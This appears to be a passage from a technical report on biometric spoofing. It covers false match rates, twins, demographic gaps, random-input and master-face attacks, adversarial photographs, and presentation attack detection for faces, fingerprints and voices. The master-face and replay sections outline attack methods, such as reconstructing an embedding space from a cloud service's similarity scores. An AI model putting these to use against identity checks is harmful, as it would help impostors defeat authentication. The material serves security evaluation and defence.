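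The assumption that tries are independent is the weaker one. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, if chance variation in light and pose decided every match, tries would be independent and five of them would succeed 0.05% of the time. If resemblance decided every match, one stranger in 10,000 would match on every try and the others never would, so five tries would succeed only 0.01% of the time. Real locks fall between these extremes, so the formula overstates how much a randomly chosen stranger gains by trying again.

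Attempts with different faces are closer to independent. Paik and Hwang measured this with ElasticFace, an open-source face recogniser, at a threshold meant to give an FMR of 1 in 10,000. Five randomly chosen faces together matched 0.054% of the people in one test set, and thirty matched 0.325%. Fully independent attempts would match about 0.05% and 0.3%.

Dependence also affects galleries, where it spreads the risk unequally among visitors. In a gallery of 1,000 people, an average FMR of 1 in 10,000 should produce a false alarm in 9.5% of searches. If half of the visitors have an FMR of 1 in 100,000 and the other half 19 in 100,000, the average FMR is unchanged and the overall false alarm rate falls only slightly, to about 9%. But visitors in the first half set off a false alarm 1% of the time, and those in the second half 17%.

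### Twins and other relatives

When an impostor is the target's twin, the chance that one attempt succeeds can be far from the FMR. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) used 5,938 pictures of 698 pairs of twins to test the face recognition programs that companies and universities had submitted to NIST. Some pictures came from immigration records, and others were high-quality portraits that researchers had taken at the Twins Days festivals between 2010 and 2018.

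At a threshold where ordinary people of the same sex would match once in 10,000 comparisons, five of the most accurate programs matched identical twins to each other 99.5% to 99.6% of the time. They matched same-sex fraternal twins, who share about half of their genes, 78% to 85% of the time, and fraternal twins of different sexes 3% to 16% of the time. In the few identical pairs that the programs told apart, the twins had differently shaped faces or one of them was wearing a hat.

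Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. Hanaoka and colleagues found that twins' scores were so close to the scores for two images of the same person that a threshold high enough to separate twins would also reject too many genuine users. Programs that were more accurate on ordinary portraits were no better at distinguishing twins. A few programs had low false match rates for identical twins, but only because they were so inaccurate that they also failed to match images of the same person.

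The ordinary FMR can't show this, because twins are a tiny share of all possible pairs. According to Grother, 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins. In a country of 100 million people with that proportion, 350,000 of the some 5,000 trillion possible pairs would be identical twins, or one in 14 billion. A recogniser that accepted every identical twin could still have an FMR of 1 in a million.

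Apple puts the probability that a random person could unlock someone else's phone with Face ID at 1 in 1,000,000. In the passage that Grother quotes, Apple adds that the probability is higher for twins, siblings who look like the owner, and children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. Wearing a mask increases it further.

Hanaoka and colleagues suggest looking for details that genes do not determine, such as the pattern of pores in the skin. Detecting these requires sharp images, but many networks shrink or compress their input to save time, which removes the details. A skin-texture method that a company patented in 2004 could reportedly tell twins apart.

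### Differences between demographic groups

The chance of a false match also depends on who the two people are. Grother charts results for one recent program, with the threshold fixed for an overall FMR of 3 in 100,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, two men born in Poland matched about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550. For a man born in Poland and a man born in Ghana, the chart shows a rate of 1 in a million, the lowest it displays.

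An impostor can exploit this by choosing a suitable victim. For example, a man who wants to travel on a stolen identity card will look for one that belongs to a man of about his own age and origin. His chance of being accepted is then the false match rate within that group, which is far higher than the rate for pairs drawn from the whole world. With five independent tries, his chance would be about 1 in 4,800 in the Polish case and 1 in 310 in the Ghanaian one. NIST uses this stricter comparison to measure demographic differences, pairing people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

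The gap can be much larger. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that in NIST's tests the false positive rate is often more than 100 times as high for the worst-served group as for the best, though absolute differences in performance between groups are often below 1%. Such small differences matter less for unlocking a phone than for searching a gallery. Rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but in a gallery of 1,000 people they produce false alarms in 1% and 63% of searches, respectively.

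False alarm rates show a similar spread in measured searches. In an example from Grother, the threshold was set to give a false alarm in 1 search in 500. Among people who were not in the gallery, about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women gave a false alarm, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for East European men.

Better photography would not remove these differences. NIST attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity and finds them even in pristine pictures. A network trained on too few faces from some group may place those faces closer together than other people's, so the same threshold accepts more false matches within that group. False rejections, by contrast, depend strongly on picture quality, and poor lighting or a badly placed camera can cause a difference between groups.

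### The dispute over the word "attack"

Specialists disagree over whether to call a zero-effort attempt an attack. In *Spoofs, Subversion & Suspicion*, a set of slides on NIST's website, Lazarick does so because of the intent behind it. Lazarick calls a presentation "subversive" if the person making it means to undermine the system's policy. Examples include gummy fingers, masks, severed fingers, forged signatures and the "zero effort imposter attempt", listed under human presentations that conform to the instructions.

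Lazarick then separates subversive presentations from suspicious ones, which appear abnormal to the capture system. The two categories only partly overlap. A patterned contact lens worn for fashion is suspicious, though its wearer means no harm. A zero-effort impostor is subversive but not suspicious, because the system is capturing a live person with an unaltered face who is following the instructions. The only other example of this kind is a genuine user who presents normally under coercion.

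Schuckers (2016), however, separates the FMR from attack metrics in *Presentations and attacks, and spoofs, oh my*. Grother covers twins and demographic differences separately from the slides on attacks, and Jain and colleagues classed the zero-effort attack as an intrinsic failure of the system. False matches can occur without an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, up to March 2026, that followed a mistaken face match. The people arrested had not presented themselves to any system. One of them, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

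The disagreement affects test results. Laboratories report the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), the share of attacks that PAD passes as genuine. If a laboratory counted 100 zero-effort attempts among the attacks, a perfect liveness check would pass all 100, because they come from live people, and all 100 would count as errors in its APCER. Measuring zero-effort attempts separately, with the FMR, avoids this problem.

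A zero-effort attempt can be measured separately and still count as an attack. Under the ISO/IEC definition, which depends on the goal of the presentation, a thief who unlocks a phone with their own face has attacked it, but a colleague who unlocks it after mistaking it for their own has not, though the score may be the same. A security assessment that lists only fakes would omit the thief's easiest option. It makes sense to count zero-effort attempts as attacks when they are deliberate, measure them by the FMR, and judge PAD on other samples.

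### Random inputs

So far the attacker has presented their own face. An attacker who can choose the input may do better, even without knowing anything about the owner. In *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) tried the crudest choice, sending random numbers.

Their attacker bypasses the camera and submits inputs through a programming interface, which this report calls an injection attack. The system expects a list of features, each scaled between 0 and 1. The attacker knows only the length of the list and fills it with random numbers drawn uniformly from that range. The input is unmodified, but it isn't a sample of any person, so it only loosely fits the definition of a zero-effort attack.

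The FMR does not give the success rate of random inputs, as Zhao and colleagues show with a single-feature example. All the owner's samples lie below 0.5 and everyone else's lie above it. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 makes no mistakes on people's samples, so both its error rates are zero. But it accepts a random number half the time, because half of all random numbers fall below 0.5.

In general, the attack's probability of success equals the share of all possible inputs that the classifier accepts, called the volume of the accepted region. The FMR is the share of other people's samples that fall in this region. The two numbers can differ greatly because people's samples occupy very little of the available space. If an owner's samples covered half the range of each of 512 features, they would fill only 1/2⁵¹² of the space, or about 1 part in 10¹⁵⁴. Nearly all the rest is empty, and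 training does not penalise a classifier for how it labels regions without examples. The classifier may therefore place its boundary far from the owner's samples and accept a vast empty region.

The experiments covered face, voice, walking style and touchscreen swipes, with four learning methods for each. The researchers trained a separate classifier for every user to separate that user's samples from other people's. For faces, they used 100 people and 512 features computed by a neural network. They sent each classifier a million random inputs and compared how often it accepted them with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

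| Face classifier | Equal error rate | Random inputs accepted | Accepted after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine (a flat boundary) | 5.0% | 15% | 11% |
| Radial support vector machine (a curved boundary) | 4.0% | 1% | 1% |
| Random forest (a vote among decision trees) | 3.0% | 78% | 0% |
| Deep neural network | 9.5% | 10% | 4% |

The random forest made the fewest errors on real people's samples, but it was by far the easiest to fool with random numbers. An attacker using them would need fewer than two tries on average. Random inputs were accepted at a rate above the equal error rate in nine of the 16 combinations of trait and method.

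Average acceptance rates also hid large differences between users. The random forest for voices accepted only 1% of random inputs overall, but nearly all of them for one user. Zhao and colleagues traced such differences to how widely people's samples vary. With artificial data, they found that the accepted region grows when the user's own samples vary more and shrinks when other people's samples vary more, because the classifier then has counterexamples in more parts of the input space.

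They also generated pictures in which every pixel had a random colour and passed them through the feature network. The linear classifier accepted 12% of these pictures and the radial one accepted 9%, although the radial one had accepted only 1% of random feature lists. The network mapped all the noise pictures to very similar features, in a tiny part of the feature space and unlike those of any enrolled user. Whether a user's classifier accepted that region was almost a matter of chance, since it had no training examples there.

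The repair in the last column, based on this diagnosis, adds random points generated around each user's average to the training data as examples of "somebody else". With this change, the random forest's acceptance of random inputs fell from 78% to zero, and its equal error rate stayed at 3%. Rejecting random pictures also required adding some noise pictures to the training data.

A face lock of the kind described earlier should suffer much less from this problem, because it accepts only embeddings close to a stored template, so no distant empty region lies on the owner's side of the boundary. Zhao and colleagues tested one such matcher, which scores a match by the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. On artificial data, it accepted almost no random inputs, though it made more mistakes on people than the trained classifiers did. The 78% is therefore a reason to be wary of systems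 that train a classifier for each user, and of judging security by the FMR alone, but it is little evidence about the locks on current phones.

### Master faces

Against a matcher that measures distance from a template, a better strategy is to choose a face whose embedding lies close to those of many other people. If 512-dimensional embeddings pointed in uniformly random directions, two of them would reach a cosine similarity of 0.3 less than once in 100 billion comparisons. Real faces match far more often at practical thresholds because their embeddings cluster in some directions and leave others empty. A face in a crowded region will match more people than a typical face does.

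A master face is the facial version of a "wolf", a sample that matches many different users' templates. The attacker doesn't need a picture of the victim, or even to know who the victim is.

Early studies produced master faces by using an image generator and an evolutionary search that kept the faces matching the most people. This work attracted attention, but Paik and Hwang recount that several follow-up studies found the attack worked only against outdated recognisers. Against modern ones, and when the attacker had realistic access, master faces did no better than randomly chosen faces. A face that matched many people in the attacker's own recogniser also lost its advantage in another. Terhörst and colleagues pointed out that some of the successful results had used recognisers that were already old at the time.

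Paik and Hwang argue that the earlier searches had been looking in the wrong place and with too little information. They treat the problem as one of coverage. Each point in the embedding space covers the people whose templates lie within the threshold distance of it. Given *Q* tries, the best choice is the set of *Q* points that together cover the most people:

maximise P(*t* lies within the threshold distance of at least one of *z*₁, …, *z*_Q)

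Here *t* is the unknown victim's template and the *z*'s are the chosen points. Two points that match the same thousand people cover no more than one does, so the second-best single face may be a poor second try. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but repeatedly adding the point that covers the most people not yet covered achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

The missing information was the arrangement of faces in the target's own embedding space. Many organisations rent face recognition from a cloud company, and their choice of company is often public knowledge. Anyone can buy the same service, submit pairs of pictures and receive a similarity score for each pair. The researchers used these scores to reconstruct the arrangement, then produced faces for the chosen points. The attack on Amazon's service cost about $100 in fees. The attacker never sees the target system's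 scores, only whether it accepts each of a few attempts.

They tested sets of 5, 10 and 30 faces, to reflect the limits that real systems place on attempts. The baseline was an equal number of randomly chosen faces. These are the results at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of news photographs:

| Tries | ElasticFace, random faces | ElasticFace, master faces | Amazon, random faces | Amazon, master faces |
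|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.054% | 0.441% (8.17 times) | 0.049% | 0.143% (2.92 times) |
| 10 | 0.109% | 0.550% (5.05 times) | 0.098% | 0.199% (2.03 times) |
| 30 | 0.325% | 1.685% (5.18 times) | 0.294% | 0.817% (2.78 times) |

With the ElasticFace recognition model, five random faces matched about 5 of every 10,000 people, while five master faces matched 44. An attacker would have needed more than 40 random faces to match as many people. Results on a second set of 10,572 people were in the same range, 2.03 to 8.17 times the baseline.

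A master-face attack still usually fails. Five master faces got past Amazon's matcher for about one person in 700. The effect on a gallery is more serious because the chance of a false match grows with the number of people in it. If the tolerated false alarm rate is 1%, a gallery can hold about 20 people when the attacker uses five random faces, but only 7 when the attacker uses five master faces.

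At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the reported improvement ranges from 1.75 to 9.5 times, but these figures are less reliable. The lowest figure comes from an acceptance rate of 0.014% among 10,572 people, which is one or two matches.

The study partly confirms the earlier negative findings. When Paik and Hwang made master faces with a different recogniser and tried them on Amazon's, five of them matched 0.039% of people in the news photographs, slightly fewer than the 0.049% that random faces matched. The master faces did clearly better than chance only at 30 tries. The attack's renewed success therefore came from access to the same service. The researchers propose that a provider could weaken the attack by adding a little random noise to the scores it returns, but they did not test this.

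All the tests used digital files, and none involved an attack on a real deployment. To fool a camera, an attacker would have to print the faces or show them on a screen, which PAD might detect. However, PAD could not rely on the face looking wrong for the account. The master faces for Amazon's service looked like white men, yet they matched women and people of other ethnic groups, because a match depends on where the network places a face, and this may not match what a person sees.

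### Where searching stops being zero effort

Many attacks fall between a stranger trying a found phone and an attacker making master faces. A gang might send whichever member most resembles the victim, or it might run photographs of 10,000 strangers through a recogniser and persuade the closest match to help. If the gang's recogniser scores faces as the lock does, then at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 the gallery formula gives a 63% chance that at least one of the 10,000 would pass, and the closest match would then need only one try.

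This is still a zero-effort attack because nobody has altered the lookalike's face, even though a gang that searches through 10,000 faces would rank well above a curious colleague on Mayrhofer and colleagues' scale of effort. The lookalike and the stranger get in through the same overlap between faces, and the same improvement in recognition would keep both out.

The false match rate (FMR) is the chance that an attack succeeds when the face is picked without regard to the victim. If the attacker selects either the face or the victim, the success rate changes and the FMR is only a baseline. To find the actual rate, a tester has to repeat the attacker's selection. Twins are an extreme case, because they look alike without the attacker having to search for a match.

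Master faces depart further from the definition of a zero-effort attack when the attacker generates them. A set chosen from photographs of real people would still consist of unmodified samples, but the faces that Paik and Hwang tested were generated by a computer. They exploit the same overlap as a zero-effort attack, much like the generated images that fool object classifiers. They aren't replays, since they don't reproduce any particular victim's features, or perturbations, since there was no original sample to preserve.

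### Natural images that classifiers get wrong

In computer vision, the equivalent of a zero-effort attack is an ordinary photograph that a classifier mislabels. ImageNet, the most widely used benchmark for general image classifiers, has 1,000 classes. A good network of the late 2010s labeled about 76% of its test images correctly, so an attacker who wanted any wrong answer would need to try about four photographs on average.

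A particular wrong label is harder to get than just any wrong label. If errors were spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes, a photograph would receive a chosen wrong label about once in 4,200 cases, a rate comparable to an FMR. In practice, errors cluster among similar classes, as they do among similar faces, so a husky is mislabeled as a malamute far more often than as a teapot.

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) collected unaltered photographs that classifiers mislabel. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, then discarded every picture that ResNet-50, a standard network, labelled correctly or gave more than 15% confidence in the correct class. The remaining 7,500 photographs form ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 labelled one of them, a fox squirrel on a wooden deck, as a sea lion with 99% confidence.

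The photographs in the collection were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so its score on them is uninformative. But DenseNet-121, which has a different design and was not used to select them, classified only about 2% correctly. The photographs exposed weaknesses that the two networks shared, such as relying on colour, texture and background.

Later networks classify most of these particular photographs correctly. Radford and colleagues (2021) compared an older network, ResNet-101, with CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures. Both scored 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet, but on ImageNet-A ResNet-101 scored 2.7% and CLIP scored 77.1%. A year later, Yu and colleagues reported 90.2% on ImageNet-A for their model CoCa.

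Like the FMR of a lock that cannot tell twins apart, the two 76.2% scores are averages over ordinary inputs, and they did not show how either network would perform on inputs chosen for their difficulty. The high scores on ImageNet-A have a similar limitation, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose photographs that a network from 2015 misclassified. Repeating the filtering against CoCa would produce a new collection on which CoCa scored zero. The effort needed to find 7,500 such photographs would be a better measure of CoCa's resistance to zero-effort attacks than its score on the old ones.

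## Replay attacks: stolen samples and artefacts that imitate the target

Better training has made classifiers much less likely to mislabel an ordinary photograph and face locks less likely to accept a stranger, but it doesn't offer the same protection against a photograph of the owner. Developers make a matcher more accurate by training it to give all pictures of one person similar embeddings, whatever the light, camera or sharpness. Printing a face and photographing the print changes these same properties. A matcher that recognises its owner in both sunlight and a dim office will therefore be insensitive to much of the change that printing introduces.

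*LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) compares zero-effort and replay attacks on fingerprint systems. LivDet is a competition that has tested detectors of fake fingers since 2009, and part of it tests complete systems, with a matcher and a liveness check. One entry, from the company Dermalog, accepted a live finger of the wrong person in 0.28% of comparisons, but a fake copy of the right person's finger in 50.7%. An impostor with a fake copy was therefore about 180 times as likely to be accepted as one using their own finger. The liveness check passed 96% of the fakes, so the matcher was almost the only barrier.

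Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, splits recognition into two questions: whether the sample matches the stored reference, and whether it comes from a live person. Because faces and fingerprints are easy to collect, a biometric system can't rely on secrecy as a password does. It needs a reliable liveness check, which would make a stolen sample useless.

### Recordings, reproductions and imitations

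The simplest copy is an exact recording, such as a voice message or a video call that the attacker has saved. It contains the features the matcher measures, in the right proportions and with natural movement, but playing it to a microphone or camera degrades it. A loudspeaker weakens the lowest and highest frequencies, and the room adds its own echo to any already in the recording.

A physical reproduction copies the target's features in another material and needs to preserve only those the matcher uses. An artificial fingerprint, for instance, must have its ridge endings and forks in the right places, but it need not feel like skin.

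In a human imitation, a living person copies the target. *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (2026) lists imitating a speaker alongside loudspeaker replay as ways to attack a voice recogniser at the microphone. The imitator presents neither a stolen sample nor an artefact, so the definition of a replay attack doesn't strictly cover imitation, though the aim is the same. The imitator may also copy the wrong features, such as the accent and rhythm that listeners notice, when the recogniser may give more weight to resonances that depend on the shape of the speaker's throat and mouth.

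| Attack | What it has to preserve | What the copy or its recapture adds or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recording played aloud | The voice's frequencies and timing | Adds a second echo and the loudspeaker's distortion; loses some frequencies |
| Printed photograph | The shape and contrast of the face | Adds paper texture and print dots; loses depth and movement |
| Video on a screen | The same, with natural movement | Adds glare and traces of the screen's pixels; loses depth |
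| Mask or wax figure | The face in three dimensions | Adds an artificial surface; loses blood flow and much of the expression |
| Artificial fingerprint | The pattern and spacing of the ridges | Adds bubbles and smears; loses pores and sweat |
| Human imitation | Whichever features the matcher measures | Nothing, because the person is live |

*A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Pooshideh, 2022) lists heavy make-up and surgery as attacks when they make one person look like another. Make-up is artificial, but the face under it still blinks, moves and has a pulse.

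### The evidence that PAD uses

Presentation attack detection (PAD) looks for the additions and losses listed in the table's last column. Passive PAD examines a picture or video without requiring the user to do anything, while active PAD requires an action, such as turning the head. Some systems also use special hardware, while others need only an ordinary camera.

Texture is the oldest and most widely used evidence among hand-designed methods. More than 45% of the studies of such methods in Pooshideh's survey used local binary patterns, which describe the fine grain of a picture in numbers. The program compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and writes 1 for each neighbour at least as bright and 0 for each darker one. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 and its neighbours, read clockwise, have 104, 101, 97, 92, 95, 99, 103 and 108, the code is 11000011, or 195 in decimal. Brightening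 every pixel by the same amount leaves the code unchanged. The program counts how often each code occurs across the face, and a classifier learns which mixtures of codes are typical of skin and which of paper.

Screens leave a more specific trace because the screen and the camera's sensor are both grids of pixels. If 105 screen pixels fall on 100 sensor pixels, the grids move out of alignment and back five times over that distance. The photograph shows faint bands 20 pixels apart, called a moiré pattern. The bands disappear if the lens blurs the screen's pixels together, so their absence doesn't prove that a face is real.

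Depth and motion help detect flat copies. When a real head turns, the nose moves further across the picture than the ears, whereas the points on a tilted print all move as parts of one plane. Pooshideh describes attackers who bend the print to give it some depth, or cut holes in it so that their own blinking shows. A wax figure or a well-made mask already has the right depth, but a mask hides the slight changes of colour that blood flow causes in skin.

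A challenge-response test checks whether the sample is fresh. Suppose the system asks for four head movements, choosing each at random from four directions. There are 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences, so a video recorded beforehand has a 1 in 256 chance of showing the right one. The test does not stop someone in a flexible mask, who can follow the instructions.

Active sensors collect evidence that an ordinary photograph lacks. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, mention near-infrared lamps, flashing lights and sensors that measure distance by timing reflected light. A phone's screen emits visible light, so a face shown on it is mostly missing from a near-infrared picture. For voices, *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* uses several microphones to map the directions from which sound energy arrives, because a loudspeaker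 radiates sound differently from a human head. The network that reads these maps has only about 6,000 parameters.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems*, argue that PAD from a single ordinary picture can only look for anomalies and does not verify that a person is present. They would restrict it to low-value transactions with a camera that the operator trusts, and they recommend active sensing for the rest. Ngan and colleagues point out that a passport office doesn't have these options when it receives a finished photograph from a shop, because it has only the picture to examine.

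### Error rates for PAD and for the whole system

Let *u* be the PAD score, which is higher the more a presentation looks like an attack, and let *T* be the threshold at which PAD raises the alarm. The main error rates are:

- APCER(*T*) = attack presentations with *u* < *T*, divided by all attack presentations of the same type
- BPCER(*T*) = bona fide presentations with *u* ≥ *T*, divided by all bona fide presentations
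- IAPAR = impostor attack presentations that the whole system accepts, divided by all impostor attack presentations

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) measures missed attacks, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) measures false alarms. Raising *T* lowers the BPCER and raises the APCER. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) also depends on the matcher. *A database for face presentation attack using wax figure faces* (2019) uses a similar whole-system measure called the impostor attack presentation match rate.

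According to *A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras*, testers compute the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) separately for each type of artefact and report the worst result. If a presentation attack detection (PAD) system misses 10 of 1,000 printed photographs and 50 of 100 masks, the pooled error rate is only 5.5%, but an attacker who knows to use a mask will succeed against PAD half the time.

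Suppose now that a matcher accepts 90% of artefacts and PAD passes 5%. If the two decisions are independent, then

IAPAR = 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%

Independence means that PAD is equally likely to pass an artefact whether or not the matcher accepts it. This assumption may be wrong, because a sharp, well-lit copy is likely to do well against both. Of 1,000 artefacts, PAD passes 50, so the IAPAR could be anywhere from zero, if the matcher accepts none of those 50, to 5%, if it accepts them all. Here the assumption can understate the risk by at most half a percentage point. It would matter more with a matcher that accepted only 10% of artefacts. Multiplying the two rates would give an IAPAR of 0.5%, but the true figure would still be 5% if the matcher accepted every artefact that PAD passed.

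Repeated attempts help this attacker too. Five independent tries, each with a 4.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 21% of the time, although five tries with the same print are far from independent. The extra check also makes the system reject the owner more often. With an FNMR of 1% and a BPCER of 3%, it rejects the owner in about 4% of attempts (1 − 0.99 × 0.97).

### How well PAD works on faces

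Ngan and colleagues tested 82 face PAD programs from 45 developers for NIST, using about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces. The programs worked passively on stored pictures, mostly stills. Every attack type was publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for all of them, but NIST didn't announce which ones it would use. Afterwards it named only the types that several developers had detected well.

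The next table gives impersonation results at a BPCER of 1%. "Tenth" is the error rate of the program ranked tenth for that type.

| Attack type | Images | APCER, best program | APCER, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen, edges and hands visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% |
| The same, with edges and hands out of view | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |
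| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 47% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 59% |

The first two rows suggest that some programs were detecting the tablet and the fingers around it more than the copied face. One program missed none of the prints and screens while the edges were visible, but fell out of the top ten when NIST zoomed in, so its error rate must have risen to about 6% or more. The perfect score on masks is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if the 207 images were independent, a program with a true miss rate of 1.4% would have a one-in-twenty chance of missing none.

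Adding the scores of four of the more accurate programs gave better results than the best single program for every type of impersonation attack, evidently because the programs relied on partly different information. No single program was best in every case. The best one for type 4 at a BPCER of 1% was not the best for type 1, and changing the threshold to limit missed attacks changed the ranking again.

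The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run tests closer to actual use. In one round, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, while another system missed 88% of screen and print attacks, against a median of 2%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The next round, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, evaluated six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports an attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) of 0% for one active system. Performance again varied widely, and Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes the state of the art in presentation attack detection (PAD) as far worse than in matching.

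A system can reach an APCER of zero by rejecting everybody, so the rate at which it rejects genuine users (BPCER) matters as much. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, photographed 634 volunteers with three smartphone models and tested nine commercial passive systems on the pictures. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. Seven of the nine kept the BPCER to 3% or less on all three phones under office lighting. Four did so in an automatic selfie app without staff to help, and only one did in dim light.

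One system rejected no genuine users in office light but rejected 66% of those photographed in the dark with an iPhone. Across all nine systems, Howard and colleagues estimate that dim light multiplies the odds of a false rejection by about four, which raises a typical BPCER from 1.4% to 5.4%. They tested no attacks, so the study cannot show whether dim light also helps impostors. But a bank whose customers complain about rejected selfies may relax the threshold, which would let more artefacts through.

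### Artefacts absent from training

The undisclosed types in the NIST test were hard to detect even though descriptions of them were public. LivDet shows more clearly what happens when attackers change their method. Most of its fake fingers came from moulds made with the finger owner's cooperation or from ScreenSpoof, which starts from fingerprint traces on a phone's screen. The most balanced complete system, from JIIOV Technology, rejected only 1.3% of live fingers as fakes, but its results on the two kinds of artefact were very different.

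| Scanner and artefact | Fakes that PAD missed (APCER) | Fakes the whole system accepted (IAPAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Dermalog, cooperative moulds | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| Dermalog, ScreenSpoof | 46.5% | 25.9% |
| Green Bit, cooperative moulds | 6.5% | 4.5% |
| Green Bit, ScreenSpoof | 49.3% | 30.5% |

PAD missed about seven times as many ScreenSpoof fakes as cooperative moulds. The matcher offset this slightly. Dividing the IAPAR by the APCER suggests that it accepted about 70% of the cooperative moulds that had passed PAD, but only about 60% of the ScreenSpoof fakes that had. A trace on a screen preserves less of the ridge pattern than a direct mould does, and the ScreenSpoof fakes lost even more of whatever PAD uses to detect a fake.

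Orrù and colleagues interpret the result as a failure to generalise to unknown attacks. But the teams chose their own training data, and some may have trained on ScreenSpoof fakes. Part of the gap could arise because these fakes are harder to tell from live fingers.

A PAD network can fail on new materials because it learns any difference that separates the live fingers from the fakes in its training data, such as the bubbles in one brand of glue. It then classifies a new fake without bubbles as live. Like a random input, the new fake can fall in a region where the classifier had no training examples. A detector could instead learn only what live samples look like and flag anything unusual. This could catch unfamiliar artefacts, but it would also flag live people in unfamiliar conditions.

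Unfamiliar conditions can also cause false alarms in ordinary detectors. A Dermalog program for fingerprints photographed by phone rejected at most 1.4% of live fingers on two iPhones and a Samsung, all represented in its training data. On a Huawei phone, which was not, it rejected 93.5%. It missed only 0.1% of the fakes on that phone, so it would have looked excellent judged by APCER alone. Similarly, the lowest IAPAR in the competition, 0.2%, does not show that the system was good, because it also rejected 99.7% of genuine users.

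Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, report higher miss rates for an artefact that earlier face PAD datasets lack, the reflection of one face in glass in front of another. Three detectors passed 80% to 96% of the frames with strong reflections as live. But the experiment used photographs on a laptop screen as its genuine faces, not living people, and the detectors passed 90% to 95% of those without any reflection. Because the detectors already accepted a plain screen replay, the result is little evidence of what the reflection added. The reflection was also weak as an impersonation, since at most 9.3% of frames matched the reflected person even with matchers set to a lenient FMR of 5%.

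### Replayed and synthetic voices

Voice recognition researchers have tested replay attacks since 2017, when the second public ASVspoof challenge covered only replay. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) credits that challenge with establishing a benchmark for replay but notes its limited range of devices and rooms. The 2019 challenge had more than 360,000 recordings in two parts: "physical access", which covered speech replayed to a microphone, and "logical access", which covered synthetic and converted speech delivered to the system as a file.

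Some detectors still make more errors on replays than on synthetic speech. *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026) describes one such detector, which had an equal error rate of 5.1% on the 2019 replay data. At the operating point for which the paper gives details, the detector missed 3.1% of replays and flagged 12% of genuine recordings. The paper's explanation is that genuine recordings also pass through a room, a microphone and a transmission line, whose distortions partly resemble those of a replay. These figures come from the development set, which researchers use while building a system, so they are weak evidence of how the detector would perform with unfamiliar loudspeakers and rooms.

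A wider range of recordings would help, but few exist. The 2019 ReMASC dataset has about 54,700 clips of 50 speakers. *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection* (2025) calls it the only replay dataset with real recordings from four microphone arrays in four environments, and proposes simulating rooms to make up for the shortage.

The latest edition, ASVspoof 5, has moved on to generated speech. According to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), its training data contains fakes from eight text-to-speech systems. The final test has 16 kinds of attack, including speech altered to fool the detector and voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. Both genuine and fake recordings go through various kinds of audio compression.

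In 2024, the detection company Reality Defender entered the ASVspoof 5 challenge and reached an equal error rate of 5.5%. By November 2026, *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) listed four commercial detectors with rates between 0.38% and 0.79% on the challenge's evaluation data. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the newer ones come from a leaderboard that doesn't document which part of the data it uses. Some of the gain may also come from training on more kinds of generated speech, since vendors can collect fakes from any generator, while the challenge's closed track allowed only its own training data.

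Low error rates on ASVspoof 5 don't carry over to loudspeaker replay, which is not among its listed attacks. A detector that looks for traces of a speech generator will find none in a recording of the victim's real voice.

### Deepfakes, shown and injected

A deepfake is a picture, video or voice recording that a generative model has made to look or sound like a real person. The model needs material from that person, such as photographs from social media or a sample of speech, and the resulting artefact has the target's features, as a print does. Xu and colleagues warn that attackers may also use a face invented by a model to pass themselves off as somebody new, but this is not a replay attack because the face does not imitate a real person.

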